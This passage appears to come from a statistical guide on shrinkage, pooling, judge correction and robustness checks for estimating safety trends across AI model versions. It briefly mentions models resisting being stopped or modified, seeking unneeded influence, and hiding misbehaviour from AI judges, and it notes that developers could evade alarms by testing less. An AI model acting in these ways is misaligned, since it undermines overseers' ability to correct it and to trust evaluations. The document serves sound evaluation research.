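| GLM | −5.4 | −2.0 | −4.2 | −3.8 |

With τ at 7.6 points, the American average is +5.9 and the Chinese average is −3.0. The difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence for splitting the families, but the split changes some estimates by more than 2 points. Giving each group its own τ has an even larger effect. The estimated τ is 12.3 points for the American families and zero for the Chinese ones, so all five Chinese families get the same estimate, and the small Qwen model's estimate changes from a rise to a fall. Four or five series are too few to justify such a strong conclusion.

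An analyst who chooses groups after seeing the results can also find a split that supports almost any conclusion. Li and colleagues found that the small Qwen model had got worse while the large one had improved. They speculate that pushing a small model hard to become more capable leaves less room for safety training. If so, model size would be a useful covariate. They rightly treat this explanation as a hypothesis, and testing it requires new data.

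The older version's rate is another possible covariate, because a model that rarely misbehaves has little room to improve. The analyst can estimate this rate from separate runs of the old version, not the runs used to calculate the change, or can model both true rates together. Otherwise, chance errors in the old rate enter both the covariate and the change, which is the new rate minus the old one. If the old rate is too low by chance, the change will look too high, so a regression would find that low rates tend to rise even if no model had changed.

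### Pooling in published AI evaluations

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents one of the more general pooling methods for evaluations. It uses a hierarchical model, which treats the scores for several tests as coming from a shared distribution and uses the data to help determine that distribution's average and spread. The model can have several levels, such as questions within subjects and subjects within domains. A low score on one reasoning test then lowers the estimate for another.

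In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated scores of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, close to the raw scores because there were so many questions. It put overall performance halfway between the two. A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. Averaging the two domain scores would also correct that imbalance, without any shrinkage.

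With less data, the assumptions about the spread would matter much more. This example used a prior under which τ is unlikely to exceed about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, although the two domains differ by about 1.8. Thousands of answers can overrule that prior, but ten answers per domain probably couldn't. At a rate near 50%, ten answers have a variance of about 0.4 on this scale, so even a τ of 0.2 gives

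B = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.04) = 0.91.

Each domain's estimate would move about nine-tenths of the way to the average. An evaluator with few series and few runs should therefore show the results for several plausible priors.

Luettgau and colleagues say that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. That would be useful because a single agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary. Their example with little data per task uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, which four language models attempted with ten repeats per task and model. But the whole dataset contains 11,650 attempts, including at least 789 for each model, so the estimates for whole models did not come from small samples.

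Most GAIA tasks had success rates near zero or 100%. A statistical model that let each task have its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution, scored better on a standard measure of expected accuracy on new data than one that didn't. This supports the choice of model, but Luettgau and colleagues didn't test whether estimates from fewer than 20 attempts come close to the true values. They could do so by fitting the model to a small part of the data and comparing its estimates with the success rates in the rest.

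*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used predictive accuracy to decide whether to pool results across tasks. It compared, on five laboratory tasks, novices who had help from a language model with novices who had only the internet. The researchers fitted some models that treated the tasks separately and others that pooled them, then chose a pooled model by comparing how well each predicted data left out of the fit. The trial took place at one point in time, so it could not estimate a trend.

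Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, tested how often GPT-4o mini refuses each of 100 harmful prompts. They chose to give each prompt an independent prior, so the estimate for one prompt didn't draw on data from the others. The model refused most prompts more than 95% of the time, but there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one less than 2% of the time. It would be hard to treat these prompts as exchangeable under a single bell-shaped prior, because a few differ sharply from the rest.

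The method chooses which prompt to run next by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty. It was no better than cycling through all the prompts when counting those with a refusal rate above 95%, because most prompts had to be run many times to establish that they passed such a high threshold. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it saved 54% to 84% of the runs. Kher and colleagues suggest hierarchical pooling across prompts as future work.

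Xie and colleagues' exam data show more clearly when pooling helps. Their method estimates each model's ability in each subject and penalizes differences between each subject's ranking of the models and a common ranking. A penalty of zero means no sharing, while an infinite penalty gives every subject the same ranking. They choose the penalty by *cross-validation*, repeatedly leaving out part of the data and checking how well the rest predicts it.

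Their theory describes the trade-off. With many AI models, the error for a subject with J_t questions is roughly proportional to the smaller of

1/√J_t and 1/√J + h,

where J is the total number of questions and h is the largest difference between a subject's ranking and the common one. Complete pooling uses all J questions but adds h, and no number of extra questions removes that bias. In simulations with 100 AI models and 18 subjects, partial pooling had clearly smaller errors than separate estimates at every level of difference between subjects. It also beat complete pooling when the subjects differed more.

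In the real data, most subjects ranked the models almost identically. The rank correlation with the common ranking was above 0.98 for many subjects, but only 0.44 for college mathematics. "Moral scenarios", perhaps the subject closest to safety, also departed from the common ranking more than most by the method's measure of difference. Complete pooling moved 271 models down by more than 1,000 places, and their median rank went from 234 to 1,399. Because the models' true abilities are unknown, we can tell from these shifts that the choice of pooling matters, but not which ranking is right. A safety evaluator could likewise estimate from the data how much each behaviour follows a common pattern, but would usually have far fewer models.

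### Predict a score from other models' results

Some methods share information across models to avoid running a whole benchmark. They use earlier models' results to find a few questions that predict the full score, then ask a new model only those questions. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) compares several of these methods with choosing questions at random. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, estimates from a random 10% of the questions were off by 3.5 percentage points on average. ZipBench and TinyBenchmarks did slightly better, at 2.6 and 3.0 points. Anchor Points did worse, at 4.8 points, as did two versions of SparseEval, at 9.7 and 18.0.

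A random subset gives an average score that is correct on average for any model, even one unlike the earlier models, because the selection doesn't depend on how those models behaved. A learned method assumes that the new model is exchangeable with the earlier ones. Suppose earlier models that refused ten chosen prompts also refused about 90% of the others. If a developer trains the next model specifically to refuse those ten, it will refuse them whether or not it refuses the rest.

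Tests of prediction methods can easily miss this problem. If researchers hold out random models from a leaderboard like the one Xie and colleagues used, most of the held-out models will be closely related to models in the training data. Holding out whole families, or every model released after a certain date, is more informative. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts a model's scores from its results on other benchmarks, also considers sparse data and a lack of similar benchmarks as possible sources of error. Evaluations of a new kind of dangerous behaviour may have both problems.

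### Correct an AI judge across many tasks

Evaluators can also share information about the measurement instead of the behaviour. AI judges are faster and cheaper than people, but biased. *Prediction-powered inference* combines a judge's scores for all the items with human scores for a random sample of them. For example, a judge might average 0.70 over all items and 0.68 on the sample, while people average 0.62 on the same sample. The judge scored the sample 0.06 too high, so the corrected estimate for all items is 0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64.

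The correction is noisy when people have scored only a few items, and a bad judge can make the estimate less precise than one from the human scores alone. In one example in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which popularised the method, a poor predictor raised the number of labelled data points needed to reach significance from 35 to 40.

*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) looks for a way to use human scores from other tasks. Averaging the corrections across tasks gives biased estimates if the judge's error differs between tasks. If the judge scores 10 points too high on one task and is accurate on another, the average correction is −5 points, which leaves the first estimate 5 points too high and the second 5 points too low. More human scores would narrow the intervals around these estimates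 but would not remove the bias.

Their solution is to use the other tasks to learn how to translate the judge's scores, and then use the target task's own human scores to correct what remains. Let Y be a human score and s the translated judge score. The estimate is

θ̂ = Ȳ_sample + λ(s̄_all − s̄_sample),

where λ sets how much to rely on the judge. The people score a random sample of the items, so s̄_sample equals s̄_all on average. For a fixed λ, the term in brackets therefore averages to zero however bad the translation is. A poor translation can widen the interval, but it can't bias the estimate.

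The translation helps only if it is nonlinear. If it adds a constant to every score, the constant cancels inside the brackets. If it multiplies every score by a constant, the best λ changes to compensate. With n human scores out of N items, the smallest possible variance is

(1/n)(1 − n/N)S²(1 − r²),

where S² is the variance of the human scores and r is their correlation with the translated judge scores. Adding or multiplying by a positive constant leaves r unchanged. A curve can increase it, for example if the judge exaggerates small differences but recognises large ones correctly.

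If humans score 40 of 186 items for a behaviour with a rate of 30%, the standard error is 6.4 points without a judge. A judge with a correlation of 0.7 reduces this to 4.6 points, and a translation that raises the correlation to 0.8 reduces it to 3.9. Even then, the change between two versions has a standard error of 5.4 points if the evaluator takes a separate sample for each version.

Emmenegger and colleagues applied the method to answers about the 2024 US presidential election to see whether three language models answered differently when users mentioned their race or political party. Each of the 72 tasks compared one model's answers under two versions of the prompt, across 186 questions. People rated the similarity of 40 pairs of answers per task, usually with five ratings per pair. In total, 5,760 participants gave about 14,400 ratings.

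Learning the translation from the other 71 tasks gave narrower intervals than standard prediction-powered inference. Nobody had human scores for all 186 questions, so the team couldn't check whether the intervals contained the true values. They could in a second experiment, which used GPT-5 mini's scores as the truth and GPT-4o mini as the judge. With few labels, intervals from every method missed the truth too often, mainly because the methods used the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the standard error. Fixing λ at 1 made them miss less often. The intervals are guaranteed to be valid only for large samples, and 40 labels may be too few.

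A shared translation helped less in simulations where the tasks were very different. A second version of the method, which mixes the shared translation with one learned from the target task, did better in those simulations but needed more labels. Both versions still correct each task separately. Shrinking the task estimates themselves can reduce the total error, but it makes it harder to give a valid interval for any one task.

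Emmenegger and colleagues used only one day's answers to the election questions, though the models had been asked them repeatedly over four months. They suggest that the same approach could share information across time, since people's biases should stay similar if the rating procedure doesn't change. An AI judge's errors might be less stable if newer models write in a different style or hide misbehaviour better. An evaluator could learn the translation from earlier rounds, but would still need some human scores from each new round to correct it. Nobody has yet shown how many human scores a reliable trend would require.

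### Trends across model versions

No published study appears to have used empirical Bayes shrinkage to estimate safety trends across model versions. One of the closest is *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which examined how safety violations varied with release date. Newer models generally committed fewer violations, and the fall was consistent for Claude and GPT but less clear for Gemini and Qwen. To separate the effects of date and model size, the study fitted a regression with a random intercept for each family. For the date, this has the form

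y_ft = α + a_f + βt + e_ft,

where y_ft is the score of a version from family f released at time t, and a_f is that family's departure from the average level. The model shrinks the levels a_f, but it gives every family the same slope β. To estimate separate trends that borrow strength from each other, the analyst would replace β with β + b_f and shrink the b_f towards zero.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) has many more rounds, with 38 evaluation runs of one AI application. It tested each measure separately for a trend. Task success fell significantly, while the share of safety tests passed averaged 97.1% and showed no significant trend.

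Ozer and colleagues' data would be a good place to try shrinking the slopes. Each family has between five and ten versions, every version was tested on the same tasks, and the data are public. But there would be only six slopes from which to estimate the spread.

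## Keep shrinkage from hiding a dangerous exception

Shrinkage lowers the average error over many series, but a safety decision may depend on the one series unlike the rest. According to *Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (Koenker and Gu, 2026), a natural objection to many empirical Bayes methods is that they can do well on average and still "fail spectacularly" for some individuals.

### How large the error can be

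Suppose a new model's true rate of misbehaviour has risen by 30 percentage points, and the evaluator measures the rise with a standard error of 6. As in the nine-family example, the estimated average change across other families is 1.5 points and τ is 7.6. The shrinkage factor is 0.38, the same as Grok's, so the shrunken estimate averages about 1.5 + 0.62 × 28.5, or 19 points. Its expected squared error is 133.4, the sum of the squared bias (119.7) and the variance (13.7), compared with only 36 for the raw estimate. If the evaluator raises an alarm whenever the estimate exceeds 20 points, the raw estimate will trigger it 95% of the time and the shrunken one only 40% of the time.

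Shrinkage increases the expected squared error for any series whose true change is more than √(s² + 2τ²) from the mean, which is 12.3 points here. If the true changes follow the normal model, about 10% of series are that far out, but shrinkage improves the other estimates enough to reduce the average squared error from 36 to 22. The model also implies that only about one series in 11,000 would truly rise by 30 points or more, so the formula treats much of any measured rise that large as noise.

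More series can make the problem worse. Efron and Morris point out that the James–Stein estimate's expected squared error for a single series can be about k/4 times that of the raw estimate, where k is the number of series. That is about twice for nine series and 2,500 times for 10,000. When there are only a few series, an exceptional result raises the estimated spread and so reduces its own shrinkage, but one exception among thousands of genes hardly affects the spread. The example above took τ from other families, so the exception could not reduce its own shrinkage.

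### Limit how far an estimate can move

Efron and Morris suggested a compromise in 1971. The analyst shrinks each estimate as usual, but if that would move it more than a fixed amount M from its measurement, the analyst moves it by only M.

With a limit of 4 points, the estimate for the true rise of 30 points averages 26. The expected squared error is at most 36 + 4² = 52, or 1.4 times that of the raw estimate, however extreme the true change is. If the normal model is right, the limit raises the average squared error only from 22 to 24.

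The table shows how this trade-off varies when τ equals the standard error, with squared errors given as multiples of the raw estimate's. The averages come from Koenker and Gu's simulations of 1,000 series, and the worst cases come from their formula, 1 + M², where M is measured in standard errors.

| Largest move allowed | Average squared error | Worst case for one series |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw estimate) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
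| 0.4 standard errors | 0.69 | 1.15 |
| 0.6 standard errors | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| 0.8 standard errors | 0.55 | 1.65 |
| 1.0 standard errors | 0.53 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 0.50 | Unlimited |

A limit of one standard error reduces accuracy very little on average and removes the worst failures. Tighter limits protect more but soon lose much of the benefit of shrinkage.

Efron and Morris also tried this on their 18 baseball players. They had deliberately included Roberto Clemente, whom they knew from other years to be an exceptional hitter. He hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats and .346 over the rest of the season. Ordinary shrinkage predicted .290, while shrinkage limited to 0.68 standard errors predicted .351. The limit reduced the largest possible expected error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw estimate, and it kept 80% of the expected reduction in error from shrinkage.

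The same limit made the prediction for Thurman Munson worse. Munson started at .178 and then hit .316. Ordinary shrinkage predicted .244, and the limited version only .218. The limit treated both players the same way because both had extreme early results, but Clemente was exceptional and Munson had mostly been unlucky. Efron and Morris could have guessed that Clemente was exceptional only because they had information from earlier seasons.

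### Use a prior that expects exceptions

Instead of setting a limit by hand, an analyst can choose a prior that allows for a few very large changes. A result known as Tweedie's formula shows why this helps. If measurements have normal errors and f is the density of the measured changes across all series, the best estimate is

θ̂ = y + s²f′(y)/f(y).

The last term is the shift. When f is normal, the shift grows in proportion to the distance from the mean. When the prior is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails, f eventually falls in proportion to one over the squared distance. The shift is then about 2s² divided by the distance, so it shrinks as the measurement gets more extreme. In the example, a measured rise of 30 points would shift by about 2.5 points.

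Gene researchers have made this change. DESeq2 pools noise estimates and also shrinks fold changes, the ratios of a gene's expression under two conditions. Its original version used a normal prior on the logarithm of the ratio. The slides *Adaptive priors for estimating effect size with genomic data* note that this prior "has thin tails" and present two heavier-tailed alternatives, ashr and apeglm. Apeglm uses a Cauchy prior. *Fast effect size shrinkage software for beta-binomial models of allelic imbalance* says that such methods aim to shrink changes that are large only because of noise and leave truly large ones alone. It also explains how to extend the methods from counts to proportions, which include failure rates.

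A mixture prior has a similar effect. The next table uses a prior in which 90% of series have a τ of 7.6, as before, and the other 10% have a τ of 30. Both groups have a mean of 1.5, and the standard error is still 6.

| Measured rise | Normal prior | Normal prior with a 4-point limit | Mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 12.9 | 16.0 | 13.9 |
| 30 | 19.1 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
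| 40 | 25.2 | 36.0 | 38.2 |

For an ordinary result, the mixture gives almost the same estimate as the normal prior. As a measurement becomes harder to explain as an ordinary series, the estimate moves back towards the measurement. How far it moves depends on how common exceptions are. If only 1% of series belonged to the wider group, the estimate for a measured rise of 30 would be 20.4 instead of 25.3. Nine families are too few to tell whether the right figure is 1% or 10%.

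With many series, you can estimate the mixture from the data. *False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016) introduced adaptive shrinkage, the method behind ashr. It works like FASH, but on single changes instead of curves. It assumes only that true changes become rarer with distance from a single peak, usually at zero.

Even this flexible prior can understate the chance of very large effects. Stephens reports that versions built from uniform distributions often make the tails slightly too short. In simulations with 1,000 series, the method also gave lower limits for the increases it detected, which should have been below the true effect 95% of the time. When the true effects were skewed but the prior was symmetric, this was so only 84% to 86% of the time. With a version that allowed for asymmetry, the figure was 92%. Safety changes may well be skewed, since a rate near zero can rise a lot but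 can fall only slightly.

Heavy tails in the noise have the opposite effect from heavy tails in the prior. If a tool sometimes fails or a judge misreads a whole batch, an extreme result is more likely to be an error, and the best estimate shrinks it more. In one of Koenker and Gu's simulations, a fifth of the noise terms had three times the usual spread. Allowing for this cut the estimates' average squared error from 0.96 to 0.66. When the noise was normal, making the same allowance raised the average squared error from 0.35 to 0.42. An evaluator should therefore look for faults in the test before deciding which kind of heavy tail to assume.

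### The chance of a wrong sign, or of a dangerous rise

An estimate doesn't show how sure the analyst can be that a behaviour got worse at all. Stephens proposes the *local false sign rate* for this. It is the probability of getting the direction wrong if forced to call each change a rise or a fall:

min[P(θ ≥ 0 | data), P(θ ≤ 0 | data)].

For example, if a change has a 95% chance of being negative, a 3% chance of being zero and a 2% chance of being positive, the analyst would call it negative. The local false sign rate is 5%, the chance that the change is zero or positive. The local false discovery rate is 3%, because it counts only the chance that the change is exactly zero.

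Stephens argues that it is better to ask whether a change is positive or negative than whether it is zero, because the data are more informative about the sign. A measured change of exactly zero could have a local false discovery rate anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on how many series the analyst thinks are unchanged. With a symmetric prior, its local false sign rate is at least 50%, whatever the analyst assumes about that number. In the nine-family example, if τ is 7.6, the local false sign rate is about 0.1% for Grok's rise and 16% for Gemini Pro's fall.

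But the local false sign rate doesn't distinguish a small rise from a dangerous one. For a measured rise of 30 points, it is below 1 in 10,000 under both the normal and mixture priors. The probability that the true rise exceeds 20 points, however, is 42% under the normal prior and 75% under the mixture. An evaluator concerned about large changes should also report the probability of one, even though it depends more on the prior.

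### Intervals that are right on average

A shrunken estimate usually comes with an interval calculated from the normal prior. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that if the true values aren't normally distributed, intervals meant to contain 95% of them may contain as few as 74%. The problem is worst when shrinkage is heavy. As a rule of thumb, the intervals still contain more than 90% of the true values if B is at most 0.7.

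Their remedy is to widen the interval enough to allow for the bias that shrinkage causes. For one series, the bias divided by the standard error of the shrunken estimate has the size

b = s|θ − μ|/τ².

An interval that extends χ of those standard errors either side of the estimate misses the true value with probability

Φ(−χ − b) + Φ(−χ + b),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Nobody knows b for a particular series, but the average of b² over all series is s²/τ². Armstrong and colleagues find the distribution of b with this average that would cause the most misses, and choose χ so that even then only 5% of the intervals miss. Their standard version also uses the estimated heaviness of the tails, which can make the intervals shorter.

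In the running example, χ is about 2.7 when calculated from the spread alone. The robust interval extends 9.9 points either side of the estimate, compared with 9.2 for the normal-prior interval and 11.8 for the raw one. But the guarantee holds only on average across series. For the model whose rate truly rose by 30 points, b is almost 3, and the robust interval contains the true rise only about 39% of the time, compared with 32% for the normal-prior interval and 95% for the raw one.

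Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the series whose intervals miss too often are roughly those whose estimates shrinkage makes worse. Guaranteeing 95% coverage for every series would remove nearly all the benefit, because such intervals can't be more than 15% shorter on average than the raw ones. If coverage only has to be 95% on average across series, the intervals can be much shorter. For estimates of how 595 areas of the United States affect children's later incomes, the robust intervals were 75% to 88% shorter than the raw ones.

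The guarantee also holds only for large numbers of series. The simulations used normal errors and 100 to 500 series, far more than the nine families here. In those simulations, the robust intervals contained at least 91.8% of the true values on average, while the normal-prior intervals contained as few as 79%.

### The largest measured change is usually too large

So far the raw estimate has looked like the safer choice, because the example started from a true rise of 30 points. An evaluator starts from the measured rises and usually pays most attention to the largest. Selecting them this way favours series whose rises were exaggerated by chance, a bias known as the *winner's curse*.

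If nine families haven't changed at all and each measured change has a standard error of 6 points, the largest measured change will still average +8.9 points. If the true changes follow the normal model with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation (τ) of 7.6, the largest measured change averages 15.9 points, but the true change in that family averages only 10.4, so the raw estimate overstates it by 5.5 points on average. Shrinkage removes this bias exactly if the model is right.

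Correcting for the selection without a prior is difficult. In *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, Hoff and Tokdar (2025) consider an interval for whichever group has the highest result. They prove that if the interval must keep 95% coverage each time a particular group is selected, whatever the true values are, its expected width is infinite. This happens because a narrow win is compatible with an extremely low true value. A group with such a low value seldom comes first, but when it does, it usually wins by very little.

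Hoff and Tokdar also show why people may want different guarantees. In their example, a county tests its schools to find an underperforming one. The superintendent may accept intervals that are right on average over whichever school the test picks. The staff of one school would want an interval that is reliable when the test picks theirs. A regulator who screens many AI models and the developer of one of them could disagree in the same way. Hoff and Tokdar's compromise uses the other groups' results to adjust for selection. Compared with methods that are right only on average, it gives better coverage for the selected group over a range of plausible values, but its intervals are wider.

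The robust intervals of Armstrong and colleagues need a similar correction if an analyst reports only the series above some cutoff. This correction requires estimating the density of the measured changes, which again takes many series.

AI evaluators face the winner's curse whenever they search for the best or worst result. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the practice of trying many prompts on a benchmark and reporting the highest score. In experiments with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, such scores could be too optimistic and could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default. The paper's method, SIREN, repeatedly splits a fresh set of questions in two, using one part to weight the shortlisted prompts and the other to score the result. When a safety tester searches for the prompt that causes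 the most failures, that prompt's measured failure rate will tend to be too high for the same reason.

Fresh data also help identify a true exception, which neither a limit nor a prior can do alone. Suppose an evaluator measures a rise of 30 points, tests both versions again on 40 new scenarios, and gets 30 again. Combining the two results halves the variance, so the shrunken estimate rises from 19 to 23 points under the normal prior and from 25 to 28 under the mixture prior. If the first result was mostly luck, the second will probably be much lower. The evaluator should also look at the second result alone, since it wasn't used in the selection.

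### Set the alarm by the costs of error

In the example, the alarm went off when the shrunken estimate exceeded 20 points. That rule makes sense if a rise above 20 points is dangerous and missing a danger is as bad as raising a false alarm, but missing a danger is usually worse.

Let p be the probability that the rise is dangerous, given the data. Ignoring a dangerous rise costs C_miss, and acting on a harmless one costs C_false. Acting has the lower expected cost when

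p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which means that p exceeds C_false/(C_false + C_miss). The next table shows the smallest measured rise that would justify action in the example, with the same two priors as before.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act if p exceeds | Measured rise needed, normal prior | Measured rise needed, mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 31.5 points | 26.6 points |
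| 9 times | 10% | 21.7 points | 19.2 points |
| 99 times | 1% | 13.7 points | 12.2 points |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the evaluator using the normal prior would miss a true rise of 30 points about 60% of the time. If a miss is nine times as bad, the lower threshold reduces this to 8% with the same prior and shrunken estimate. Much of the danger in shrinkage therefore comes from comparing a best guess with a safety limit and ignoring the probability that the true value is higher.

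How much a false alarm matters depends on what the evaluator does next. Running another 80 tests takes little effort, so a 1% chance of danger may be enough to justify it. Under the normal model, about one family in ten would reach that threshold in each round, so the extra testing would be manageable. Delaying a release is a much more serious step and should require a higher probability. An evaluator can set both thresholds in advance and use the extra tests to check whether a family that reached the lower one also reaches the higher one.

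Poorly tested models need a separate rule. With a measured rise of 22 points and a standard error of 6, the normal prior gives an 11% chance that the true rise exceeds 20. With the same measured rise but a quarter as many scenarios, the standard error doubles to 12 and the chance falls to about 2%, because the estimate shrinks much further towards the average. A developer could then avoid an alarm by testing less. Requiring a minimum precision before a result counts as reassuring would prevent this.

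### Report the raw and shrunken estimates together

For a measured rise of 30 points, the different methods give the following results.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Chance that the rise exceeds 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | +30 | +18 to +42 | 95% |
| Normal prior | +19 | +10 to +28 | 42% |
| Mixture prior | +25 | +12 to +39 | 75% |

The probability in the first row treats all changes as equally likely beforehand. Readers would not know from the normal-prior estimate alone that the model's measured rise was 30 points, or that the answer depends so much on the prior. They also might not realise from the raw estimate alone that it came from the most extreme of nine families.

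A wide gap between the two estimates is a good reason to check the prior. If the normal model were right, a set of nine families would include a measured change this far from the mean only about 3% of the time. Such an unlikely result is a reason to suspect a real exception or a fault in the test, and to investigate both before relying on the lower figure.

The evaluator should also publish each standard error, the number of series examined and the rule for choosing which ones to highlight. For a model that never failed, the report should give the upper limit on its failure rate. Readers who weigh errors differently or disagree about how common exceptions are can then set their own thresholds.

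## Test the estimates and predict the next version

A shrunken estimate depends on a standard error, a prior and a choice of which series to pool, and the results can look reasonable even when one of these is wrong. An analyst can look for such mistakes by rerunning an unchanged model, simulating data with known trends, leaving out one series at a time, and holding out the last round. These checks work best in this order because wrong standard errors make the later ones hard to interpret.

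### Rerun an unchanged model

If an evaluator tests the same model twice, the true change is zero, so any change the method finds is false. Kaplan's October 2026 instrument for detecting drift in models' dispositions (their stable tendencies to behave in certain ways) relies on this check. It uses 30 questions to test whether a model turns down resources or influence that its task doesn't require, 30 to test whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests that it should refuse. A separate language model labels each reply as aligned or not.

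Kaplan tested 40 configurations of two small open models, which differed in their extra training and settings, and asked each configuration every question twice. The 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 configurations on the first set of questions, one on the second and none on the third. An accurate method would average six false changes in these 120 comparisons, and chance could easily explain why there were only three.

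With 40 reruns, five or more false changes would be a warning sign, since an accurate method produces that many only about 5% of the time. A method with a true error rate of 15% would fail this test about three times in four. Ten reruns are much less informative, because the warning sign would be three or more false changes, and the same faulty method would produce that many only 18% of the time.

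The rerun should also vary whatever will differ between real rounds. When Kaplan ran the unmodified model on different server instances, the readings varied by up to about 3 percentage points. Two samples from one server can't reveal this variation, so an evaluator who tests models months apart should also rerun the old model months apart.

A method that never reports a change would pass this check, so the evaluator must also know how large a change the test can detect. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the change a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On the first set of questions, this was about 3 points for a model that gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models with more varied answers. On the harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so finding no change there is only weak evidence that the model stayed the same.

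When a comparison finds no change, Kaplan therefore reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For one retrained model this range was ±3 points, which is much more informative than "no significant difference". Detecting changes in rare behaviours takes far more data. An evaluator needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model to have the same 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

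### Simulate data with known trends

Next, the analyst simulates a table with the same numbers of series, rounds and runs as the real one, using chosen true trends plus version-level variation and sampling error. The analyst then runs the full analysis on it. After repeating this a thousand times, the analyst counts how often the intervals contain the true slopes and how often an alarm flags a dangerous series placed among ordinary ones.

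The tests should check whether intervals are too narrow. In the earlier three-round example, each version had 80 runs, and versions varied around the line with a standard deviation (ω) of 5 points. An analyst who leaves out ω would calculate a standard error for the slope of 3.6 points instead of 5.1, and intervals meant to contain 95% of the true slopes would contain about 84%. With 4,100 runs per version, they would contain only 22%.

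Simulation can also show that there are too few series to estimate the prior. Suppose nine series have true changes that vary with a standard deviation (τ) of 7.6 points, and each measured change has a standard error of about 6.5. In about 9% of simulated tables, the DerSimonian–Laird formula estimates τ as zero, and every series then gets the same shrunken change.

A model has an advantage on data simulated from its own assumptions, so the analyst should repeat the test on data that violate them, such as data with a few very large rises or a shift that affects every series at once.

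### Leave out one series

To test whether the other series really are informative about series i, the analyst refits the model without it and predicts its measured change. The prediction is the average of the remaining series, μ̂₋ᵢ, and the variance of its error is

s_i² + τ̂²₋ᵢ + Var(μ̂₋ᵢ).

If the model is right, about 95% of the measured changes should lie within 1.96 standard deviations of their predictions.

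A normal distribution fitted to the other eight model families predicts a change of −1.1 points for Grok, with a standard deviation of 8.0. Grok's measured rise was 22.8 points, 3.0 standard deviations above the prediction. If the normal distribution were right, only about 2% of sets of nine families would include a result that extreme, which is a reason to consider a prior that allows for exceptions.

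It is also a bad sign if removing one series greatly changes the estimates for the others. Removing Grok reduces the estimated spread and lowers GPT's shrunken rise from 10.4 points to 5.6, even though GPT's own data are unchanged. If several series come from the same AI models, as when one study measures many behaviours, the analyst should remove all of a model family's series together.

The average alone would not reveal a large change in one behaviour. In a preliminary run, Kaplan compared a model trained on harmful medical advice with one trained on correct advice. Averaged over seven kinds of behaviour, the share of aligned replies fell by only 2.6 points, within the noise, but on self-interest it fell by about 18. Kaplan then wrote new questions for that behaviour and measured a fall of 12 points. The winner's curse probably explains some of the difference between the two measurements.

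### Hide the last round

The analyst can also test whether a trend helps predict the next version by hiding the most recent round, fitting the trend to the earlier rounds, and comparing the forecast with the hidden result. The comparison should include the raw trend, the shrunken trend and a forecast of no change. If neither trend beats the no-change forecast, the analyst has no good reason to extrapolate.

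A straight-line forecast can fail badly, as it does for Google's Gemma models. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used an automated tester to measure how often attacks drew harmful answers from four generations. The success rate was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. A line through Gemma 2 and 3 predicts 48.4% for Gemma 4, which is 36 points too high. A no-change forecast is 21 points too high. The average of the first three generations, which ignores any trend, is 24.7%, or 12 points too high.

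Mitra ran the tester three times on each generation. All three results for Gemma 3 (32.9% to 35.2%) were higher than every result for Gemma 2 (9.7% to 30.6%) and Gemma 4 (7.5% to 14.8%). But comparing two generations involves only six results, which can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those splits separate the results completely. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, so Mitra rightly calls the pattern directional rather than statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper gave p-values of about 0.03 because of a programming error that testing on simulated data with no true difference would have exposed.

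The three runs repeated the tester's search but not the models' training, so they are technical replicates. The result also depends on an AI judge. When the judge labelled an answer harmful, a larger model agreed in only 34 of 46 cases. The ordering of the generations still seems fairly robust, because it was the same when Mitra counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, and Gemma 3 also had the highest rate in a simpler test without the search.

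One model family could be unusual. In *The Moving Target*, a July 2026 audit, Fan, Li and colleagues tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with 200 questions per benchmark and three prompt formats. Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, compared with 2.2 points expected from chance if the models hadn't changed. That average stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 points when they left out any one benchmark or model family. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons, so newer generations were not reliably better.

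The scores Fan and colleagues published are enough to forecast the third generation, though they did not try to do so. The scores form 20 series, one for each benchmark in each model line. The table compares five forecasts by the square root of their average squared error.

| Forecast for the third generation | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The first change repeats in full (raw trend) | 17.0 points |
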